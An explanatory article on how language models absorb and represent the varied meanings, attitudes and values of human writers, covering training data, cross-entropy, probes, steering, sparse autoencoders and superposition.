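# How language models represent the many human meanings absorbed from human-written text

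## How is a language model made from human writing?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Developers train them on trillions of words. People wrote most of this text for other people to read, including news, manuals, novels, court opinions and arguments on web forums. Those writers use the same words in different senses and disagree about what is right, and a single network has to predict text from all of them.

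### One sentence through the network

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "We moored the boat and sat on the bank". A program first splits the sentence into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model handles as units. For example, Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI, has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). A common word such as "boat" normally has its own token, rarer words are split into pieces, and the number 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. In English web text, a token averages a little under five characters.

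The program then looks up a list of 3,072 numbers for each token in a table learned during training. At this point, the list for "bank" is the same whether the surrounding text is about boats or loans.

The lists pass through 60 layers, and each layer has two parts. The first, attention, compares a token with the tokens before it, gives each of them a weight, and brings over a weighted mix of the information they carry. The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Both parts add their result to the list they received. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule is

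$$x_{\text{new}} = x + M(x)$$

where $x$ is the list and $M(x)$ is whatever the attention or feed-forward part computed from it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call its state at a given layer and token an activation. Since the layers only ever add, whatever an early layer contributed stays available to later ones, unless some layer adds its opposite.

By the time the list for "bank" has gone through several layers, attention can have drawn on "moored" and "boat", so the list can now mark the riverside sense. Attention looks backwards only. In "The bank was steep" the network has almost nothing to go on when it reaches "bank", and it is the lists for the later tokens that can carry the settled sense. (The 3,072 numbers can record far more than 3,072 properties, because properties can share the space along slightly overlapping directions, an arrangement called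 superposition.)

At the end the network turns the final list for the last token into a score $z_i$ for each of the 200,000 entries in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to one. After "sat on the bank", a full stop or "of" should get a large share and "mortgage" very little. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

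### Pretraining and the base model

Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they are random before training. In pretraining, the developers run the network on real text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens this way, with each adjustment based on about 100 million tokens at first and 134 million later.

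The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early way to make such a model act as an assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

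### What the text contains and who wrote it

The Allen Institute for AI released its model Olmo 3 with the training data and an unusually full account of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main stage of pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code, and most of the rest from mathematical pages and papers. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Other open recipes use at least as large a share of web text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that web text makes up about 80% of the first-stage mix for the model SmolLM3 and 93% for Marin, while code makes up 12% and 6%, respectively.

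The web pages used to train Olmo 3 were selected in ways that favored some kinds of writing over others. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam, adult sites, duplicates and everything that was not in English, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page by how closely it resembled question-and-answer and chat data, and the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. They also gave science and software a larger share than those subjects have on the web. As a result, Olmo 3 learned disproportionately from people explaining things in English, often technical things.

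Web pages no longer always have human authors, either. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors over 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that a language model had written or revised text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The figure was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least-connected. Training collections probably contain a smaller share, because they include many years of older crawls. Olmo 3's web text, for example, stops at the end of 2024. The growth that Visokay and colleagues report, 8.1 percentage points a year, implies that the share of such pages on the web was somewhere around 11% then.

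Developers also use models to write training text, which is called synthetic data. For the Trinity models, the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by having models rephrase web pages, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructional tone. If all of that text went into the 20-trillion-token mix prepared for Trinity Large, models wrote about two-fifths of the mix, though much of the content came from existing web pages. Olmo 3 received most of its synthetic text late in training. Its main training stage was followed by a much shorter one of 100 billion tokens, more than 57% of which were synthetic.

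The pretraining text described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about moral situations, which the company assembled from two research collections of everyday situations, norms and actions. NVIDIA then used Qwen3, another company's model, to write step-by-step reasoning for a sample of the questions. So Nemotron learned some of its moral reasoning from text that Qwen3 wrote about situations people had described.

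People outside the companies that make the leading commercial models cannot tell what percentage of the training text humans wrote. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, the highest option on the form. It lists human-generated text and synthetic data, some of it from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, code, physical texts that the company acquired, chats from users who permit it, and synthetic text. Neither company gives proportions. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that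 finds and grades these summaries, gave both a D+ for usefulness.

### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It takes much less time than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues spent 56 days on the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 47 on the base model and 9 on everything after. They first trained the model to reproduce good replies to a wide range of requests. Next they adjusted the weights to favour the better of two replies, using pairs of replies as training data. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

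Judgements about which reply is better can come from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who choose between answers. Judgements can also be based on written principles. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and one way to use such a document is to have a model compare replies against it. Models now do more of this supervision. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

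The network still computes probabilities for the next token, but the text it continues is now a dialogue, and the probable continuations are the replies of one character, the Assistant.

### Two senses of "distillation"

When people say that a language model distils human writing, they mean that pretraining compresses what a vast number of texts have in common into one set of weights. Trinity Large was trained on about 42 tokens of text per weight, so it cannot store all of that text and has to learn regularities that hold across many writers.

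In the narrower sense used in machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a recent example, NVIDIA trained more than ten teacher models, each specialised in some domain, then had the student write its own answers while the teachers guided it token by token. Developers also distil in this sense when they train on synthetic text or, unintentionally, on web pages that a chatbot wrote. As Visokay and colleagues point out, earlier models then help set the style and norms of later ones.

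Training a student model on a teacher model's text affects whose meanings the student learns. Post-training made some ways of speaking much more likely than others in the teacher's text, so the student sees a narrower range of them than the web provides, even when every fact in the text originally came from a person.

### Word meaning, attitude and value

The word "bank" has several senses, but every competent reader would agree that it means a lender in the sentence "The bank took her house in December."

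A writer's attitude towards what the words describe, such as approval, contempt or doubt, is separate from what the words mean. A neighbour might write the sentence in anger and a clerk might write it as a plain record, but "bank" would mean the same in both. A reader usually has to infer the attitude from the surrounding text.

A value is a consideration about what is good, right or worth pursuing that someone states or shows in their behaviour. If the neighbour adds, "They could have waited until spring," she is putting mercy ahead of the terms of a contract. The clerk may hold the opposite view, or share hers without saying so.

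To predict the neighbour's letter well, a model needs to represent the sense of "bank", her anger and her view of what lenders owe to people. But a model can represent a value without acting on it, so the same model may not favour mercy when it answers a question about debt as an assistant. Researchers therefore need tools for looking inside the network as well as for testing what it writes.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

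A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from activations. To build one for the two senses of "bank", researchers collect the activations at that word in many sentences, label each sentence "river" or "money", and fit one weight $w_i$ for each number $x_i$ in the activation. They fit the weights to make the sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$ high for one label and low for the other. If the sum also separates the two senses in sentences not used in the fitting, the activations contain information about the word's sense.

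A successful probe does not show that the network uses the distinction. The researchers fitted the probe, and the network's later layers may combine the same numbers differently, without using the distinction. The probe may also have picked up something that merely tends to accompany the label. If the "river" sentences are all in the past tense and the others are not, a probe that detects only tense will pass the test.

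Steering tests for use. The researchers take a direction $v$, add some multiple of it to the activations while the model is running, and see whether the output changes as they predicted:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the residual-stream activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave a direction for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile". They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people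 583.

The "blissful" direction, used as a probe, gave higher readings on activities the model preferred (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" direction gave lower ones (r = −0.74). To test whether the directions also influenced these preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues added each direction to the activations for half the activities and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 directions they tried, the probe correlations closely predicted the steering effects (r = 0.85).

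This is good evidence that later layers respond to these directions. It is somewhat weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a strong intervention can put the network into a state that no normal text would produce. Removing a direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears is a useful further test.

Probes and steering both need someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

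$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Here the $d_i$ are the directions in the dictionary and the $f_i$ say how strongly each is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one from the passages where it is active. The labels are therefore open to the same doubts as a probe, and the same remedy applies. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues found features that were active where people in the training text were flattering, secretive or sarcastic. Adding those features to the activations made the Assistant behave in the same ways.

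## Why does predicting text make a model learn many speakers' meanings?

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gives to each next token. Keeping track of meanings and values still improves that score, because people who mean different things or hold different views go on to write different words.

### What the training score rewards

If the writer's next token is $x$ and the model gave it probability $q(x)$, the loss for that token is $-\log q(x)$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the token a probability of 50%, and 4.61 nats if it gave 1%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

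Suppose many writers reach the same point in a text, and let $p(x)$ be the share of them who continue with token $x$. The model's average loss at that point is the cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

Writing $-\log q(x)$ as $-\log p(x) + \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ splits the sum into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$$

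$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, which measures how much the writers vary. Training cannot reduce it because it depends only on the writers. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from the model's probabilities differing from the writers' shares. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the whole spread of what people write. If 3% of writers end a sentence in an unusual way, the best prediction gives that ending a probability of 3%.

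A model's loss on each word is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the word that was actually written. This loss grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so leaving out the words a minority uses increases it greatly. Giving a little probability to words that nobody uses increases it far less.

The target $p$ measures how often people write a given continuation, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase.

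### Two views on telling a friend

Suppose 70% of the text containing the words "If your friend's husband is cheating, you should" comes from writers who think friends owe each other the truth. They continue with "tell" 80% of the time. The other 30% comes from writers who think a marriage is private. They continue with "tell" only 10% of the time, and usually write something like "stay out of it" instead.

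With no other information, the best probability for "tell" is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

Counting only whether the next word is "tell", a model that predicts 59% has an average loss of 0.677 nats, all of it entropy. A model that predicts 80%, as if everyone held view A, pays an extra

$$0.59\log\frac{0.59}{0.80} + 0.41\log\frac{0.41}{0.20} \approx 0.115 \text{ nats}$$

per token. If it went further and gave "tell" 99%, its loss would be 1.89 nats, nearly three times the minimum.

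But 59% describes neither group of writers. A model can do better if the earlier text hints at who is writing. Suppose the post began, "What happens in a marriage is nobody else's business", and people with view B are six times likelier to write that. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer holds view B rises from 30% to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 6}{0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.72$$

If the cue matters only for what it reveals about the writer's view, the probability of "tell" falls to $0.28 \times 0.8 + 0.72 \times 0.1 \approx 0.30$. A model that ignored the cue and stayed at 59% would incur about 0.18 nats of extra loss on average. One that could always tell the two groups apart would reduce its average loss on this sentence from 0.677 to 0.448 nats. Nobody labels the writers during training, but a network that infers their views gets a lower loss.

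The same reasoning covers any number of possible sources $s$:

$$p(x \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{text so far})\; p(x \mid s, \text{text so far})$$

The model averages the sources' predictions, giving more weight to sources that better explain the text so far. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), every training sequence came from a new artificial language, so the model could lower its loss only by inferring the language from earlier tokens in the sequence.

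A language model cannot keep a separate entry for every writer, but it may be able to infer an unfamiliar writer's habits from the text in front of it. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes similar behaviour in transformers trained on artificial documents, each written from one "topic", meaning a fixed set of word frequencies. The transformers behaved as if they had learned the particular topics when the data had little diversity, but with more diversity they came to behave like a predictor that works out the frequencies from the current document.

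What a model writes can understate the variety it has learned. If the program always picks the likeliest token, it will write "tell" every time, although the network still gives the alternatives 41%. A milder and very common setting, temperature, sharpens the probabilities before the program picks. At a temperature of 0.5, the 59% becomes 67%. (Post-training can also narrow the probabilities themselves.)

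### Learning a word from its company

Linguists proposed that how a word is used reveals its meaning long before neural networks could exploit the idea. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings occur in different surroundings. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in nearly the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" do not. J. R. Firth made a similar point in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

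Early language models used context crudely. The N-gram models described in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) counted which words had followed the previous few words in a collection of text. Most long sequences never occur in such a collection, so plain counts give no information about them. Neural networks address this problem by giving similar contexts similar internal numbers, so that what they learn from one sentence carries over to others.

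In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google trained small networks to predict words from their neighbours, which gave every word its own list of numbers. Words that appeared near similar words got similar lists. Subtracting the list for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen". But each word had only one list, so the riverside and lender meanings of "bank" shared a list, and these networks had no later layers to separate them.

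The word "moored" makes a riverside more likely, just as "nobody else's business" makes view B more likely. Word sense and speaker are both hidden facts that affect what comes next, and knowing one often helps to infer the other. For example, "sick" probably means something different in a skateboarder's post than in a nurse's notes.

### Language models as models of agents

What people write depends on what they believe, want and intend to communicate, but a language model receives only the resulting text. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, claimed that language models sometimes infer part of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions while predicting the next word, and that these inferences then influence what the models write.

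To illustrate, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, including statements that contradicted each other. Each article had a single author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations after five tokens identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to its average for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

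The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but A-type authors' articles were consistent with each other, and so were B-type authors' articles, so the network had to learn which claims go together. The same applies to odd opinions in real text. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe, even if few people do.

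The network could continue an article by any of the encyclopedia's authors, but it had no single view of the subject matter, so Andreas was careful not to attribute beliefs to the network as a whole. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this idea to chat assistants.

### What trained models pick up about a writer

Ten-statement articles by three types of author are much simpler than the text on the web, but recent models can sometimes name who wrote a real text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers.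 It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The journalist Kelsey Piper had already reported, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her unpublished drafts.

Familiarity with the writer mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. This fits the idea that models learn how particular people write by predicting their text. A reviewer's specialism also narrows down who could have written a review, so style may not explain the whole result.

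Inferring a writer's outlook is closer to the example of the two views, and models from 2024 could already do it to some extent. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether forum users were Republicans or Democrats. They measured accuracy by F1, on which random guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.62 from a user's comments in a single Reddit community, political or not. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user, it scored 0.80 from non-political comments alone. The revealing words included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which do not state a political view but make one party more likely.

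These experiments question an assistant directly, so they do not show whether a network keeps track of the source while it is only predicting text. This is hard to check on ordinary writing because nobody knows the true hidden causes behind it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) treats training text as the output of a hidden process that changes over time, but notes that any distribution over sequences can be described this way. The description alone therefore does not show that a model tracks people's views.

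One way around the problem is to add a hidden cause to the text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents alone. A linear probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model and the switching rule would have been right 76.2% of the time.

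A comparison network, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached about 52% on the same documents. The two networks did equally well up to the first switch in each document. This suggests that the main network had learned both the order of the ring and the marks each direction left on the text. The hidden cause was artificial, though, and a probe cannot show that the network used its estimate.

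Probes on natural text are harder to interpret. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six small open models on German texts written by people and by AI. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well in every model, before and after post-training. But simple word counts did as well or better, so the probes might have been detecting little more than vocabulary. A probe trained on newspaper articles tended to classify human chat messages as AI-written and AI messages as human-written.

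The models' own answers about authorship were often near chance, and in 14 of 18 comparisons they were less accurate after post-training. Recent frontier models do much better on longer texts. When Desai and colleagues asked models who had supplied a text's ideas and who had worded it, Claude Fable 5.2 got both right 91% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's activations, with 94% to 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes can't show whether the model represents its users.

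Evidence that a network uses what it infers goes back to 2017. Andreas recounts how Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

He also cites a 2022 test by Lin and colleagues, made up of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. An early model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. The figure rose to 58% when an introduction attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the added text gave examples of conspiracy theories. The added text contained no answers to the test questions, but it changed the sort of author whose text the model was continuing.

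### A summary of human records

A network that can continue text by many different authors is hard to describe as one mind with one set of opinions. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to think of it as a mind at all. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model condenses written culture in a similar way, and it can also recombine what it has condensed. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

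Farrell and colleagues' view is compatible with much of what Andreas says, since he also denies that the network as a whole has beliefs. They differ mainly in emphasis. Farrell and colleagues stress that humans wrote the text and that the model summarises their records, while Andreas focuses on how a good summary has to include the way people's beliefs and aims lead them to write what they do.

Farrell and colleagues go further and say that scaling up such models will not turn them into intelligent agents. In a follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to see the models as developing into self-motivated agents. The argument is most convincing for base models, which are trained only on human records. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone has written it down, so a model trained this way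 is no longer only a summary of what people wrote.

### Whose meanings get left out

The 70% in the example is a share of text, not of people. If both views had the same number of supporters, but supporters of view A wrote seven posts for every three from the other side, the text would still split 70 to 30. Developers change the proportions again when they filter and repeat pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, and the model learns the resulting distribution. Andreas reviewed only experiments in English, and he expected models to infer much less about writers in languages with little training text.

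Even a good inference about a writer relies on what is typical. Older people tend to write more formally, so formality is a useful clue to age, but it misleads when a teenager writes formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models misjudged writers' ages in three texts chosen to go against the stereotype. Three texts are too few to show much about how often this happens.

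Networks also learn rare uses less well because they have a limited number of weights and cannot match $p$ exactly. At best, training finds the network with the smallest average divergence from $p$ over the text, as Aboulalaâ notes. Ignoring the remark about marriage adds 0.18 nats to the loss each time the remark occurs. If it occurs once in a million tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.00000018 nats, and the network can probably reduce the average loss more by using the same weights for something common. Farrell and colleagues accordingly expect large models to be least accurate where training data are sparse, and worry that this could make culture more uniform.

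The authorship results of Desai and colleagues show the same unevenness. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by unknown writers. A model may still understand a writer it cannot name, and it can adapt to a new voice over a long passage. But it starts from what is usual among the writers it has seen, and a short message may not contain enough for it to adapt.

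## How can one network keep so many meanings apart?

A token's activation holds only a few thousand numbers, but it has to record which sense of a word applies, what the writer seems to think, and much more.

### From one "bank" to two

The word "bank" means a riverside in "We moored the boat and sat on the bank" and a lender in "She took the cheque to the bank", but the lookup table supplies the same list of numbers for both. If one direction in activation space separates the two senses, with positive readings for a riverside and negative readings for a lender, the table's list might give a reading of −0.2, because web text mentions lenders more often than riversides.

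Attention then adds information from the rest of the sentence:

$$x'_{\text{bank}} = x_{\text{bank}} + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, the weights add up to one, and $v_j$ is what that token supplies. If "moored" and "boat" each get a weight of 0.3 and supply 1 along the direction, and the other words supply nothing, the reading rises from −0.2 to 0.4. In the other sentence, if "cheque" gets a weight of 0.6 and supplies −1, the reading falls to −0.8. The list for "bank" now includes information from other words in the sentence, and the feed-forward part can respond to the combination. If it adds 0.5 in the first sentence and −0.3 in the second, the readings become 0.9 and −1.1.

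These numbers are invented, and a real network spreads the computation over many layers. But experiments on these networks find that the senses separate gradually.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests for this separation in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The team took 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, the dataset treats "space" as having one meaning in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth", and another in a sentence about astronauts. The researchers kept only words that GPT-2 handles as a single token, so the word starts as the same list of numbers in both sentences.

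They then trained sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations using a dictionary 32 times as large as the activation, which for GPT-2 small makes 24,576 features. For each pair, they checked whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both sentences. Their measure of how well the features separate senses is specificity:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{different-meaning pairs with different top features}}{\text{all different-meaning pairs}}$$

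Specificity generally rose with depth. Within a layer, it was higher for the attention output than for the feed-forward part or the residual stream, as expected if attention brings in the context.

A dictionary that gave every sentence its own top feature would score 100% on specificity but be useless, because it would also separate sentences in which the word means the same thing. Minegishi and colleagues therefore also reported F1, which is higher when a dictionary gives the same feature to the same meaning. Two newer autoencoder designs had lower F1 than the older standard one, although they were developed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. Larger dictionaries improved F1 only up to a point.

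### Storing more features than dimensions

The direction that separates the senses of "bank" is one of a huge number that a network needs. If each property's direction had to be at right angles to all the others, a network with 4,096 numbers per activation could represent at most 4,096 properties. Superposition allows more by letting the directions overlap slightly.

The smallest useful example has two dimensions and three features. Suppose a network has only two numbers per token and has to record whether the text concerns boats, loans or violins. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

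$$d_{\text{boat}} = (1, 0), \quad d_{\text{loan}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_{\text{violin}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If the text is only about boats, the activation is $d_{\text{boat}}$, and the readings for boat, loan and violin are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, since the text has nothing to do with loans or violins. A threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero changes the readings to 1, 0 and 0. Feed-forward layers apply a similar rule.

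Features interfere with each other when they occur together. For a story about a boat bought on credit, the activation is $d_{\text{boat}} + d_{\text{loan}}$, and the readings after the threshold are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are still present at half strength. If the story also includes a violin, the three directions cancel to (0, 0) and all three features are lost. The arrangement therefore depends on features being rare. If each of the three appears independently in one text in twenty, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of texts.

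With more dimensions, even random directions barely interfere. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream. The overlap between two directions of length one is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Pick two at random and turn the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to one, so each square averages 1/4096, and a typical coordinate has a size of

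$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

About two-thirds of random pairs have a cosine within 0.016 of zero, and 95% are within about 0.031.

The number of directions that fit is enormous. In $n$ dimensions, the chance that a random pair has a cosine larger than $\varepsilon$, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, it must be possible to choose $N$ directions that all stay within the limit as long as

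$$N < e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at least about 28,000 directions if the cosine similarity between any two is limited to 0.1 in absolute value. Raising the limit to 0.2 makes room for at least about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

The number of features that can be active at the same time is much smaller. Suppose $k$ features are present at strength 1 and the network checks for another one that is absent. Each of the $k$ adds a small random overlap to the reading, and together they typically add up to $\sqrt{k/4096}$. For 50 active features that is 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 would then let through about three false readings for every million absent features. With 200 active features the typical interference is 0.22, and the same threshold would let through about 12,000. So a network can afford a vast stock of meanings provided that any one token calls on few of them.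 (Training can also arrange the directions better than chance, by keeping apart the features that often occur together.)

### Recovering the features

Someone who sees only an activation has the reverse problem of finding the few features that produced it. In the two-dimensional example, the three directions add up to zero, so the activation for boats has more than one explanation. It equals $d_{\text{boat}}$, but it also equals $2d_{\text{boat}} + d_{\text{loan}} + d_{\text{violin}}$. A sparse autoencoder chooses between such explanations by minimising

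$$\Big\|x - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that grows with the strengths of the features in use. Both explanations reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the feature strengths add up to 1 in the simple explanation and 4 in the other, so the autoencoder uses the simple one, boats. It also learns the directions themselves by minimising the sum of the two terms over a very large number of activations.

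The penalty for using features makes the autoencoder slightly understate their strength. With the $\lambda$ of 0.05 that Minegishi and colleagues used, a lone feature of strength 1 is best recorded as 0.975. The penalty causes a more serious problem when two properties always appear together. If they lie at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalized strengths total 2 when the properties are listed separately, but only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, when a single direction combines them. The autoencoder then tends to learn "boat bought on credit" as one feature even if the network treats boats and loans separately, so the dictionary partly reflects the rule used to train it.

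Autoencoders also leave out some of the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model's predictions get when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate comes from a forum comment about the autoencoders of 2024, and later ones may do better. But the missing information was evidently useful for prediction, and a list of labelled features doesn't show what it was.

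Some things that networks represent do not fit along a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. A direction pointing at Monday gives readings of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, so it cannot distinguish the two days in each pair. An autoencoder can instead learn a separate feature for each day, but only the angles between the seven directions then show the order of the days. A researcher who studies the features one at a time would miss that order.

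Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break whole models down into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned thinking that a model does not write down. Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of that work, so the change is not a judgment on autoencoders.

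### Ambiguous words and mixed neurons

The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed list of numbers back, multiplied by that number:

$$M(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds, and $w_j$ is what it adds. Neurons are the obvious place to look for meanings, because the network is already divided into them and researchers don't have to train a second network.

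According to Anthropic (2023), researchers had largely given up on this approach because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so most neurons have to take part in several features.

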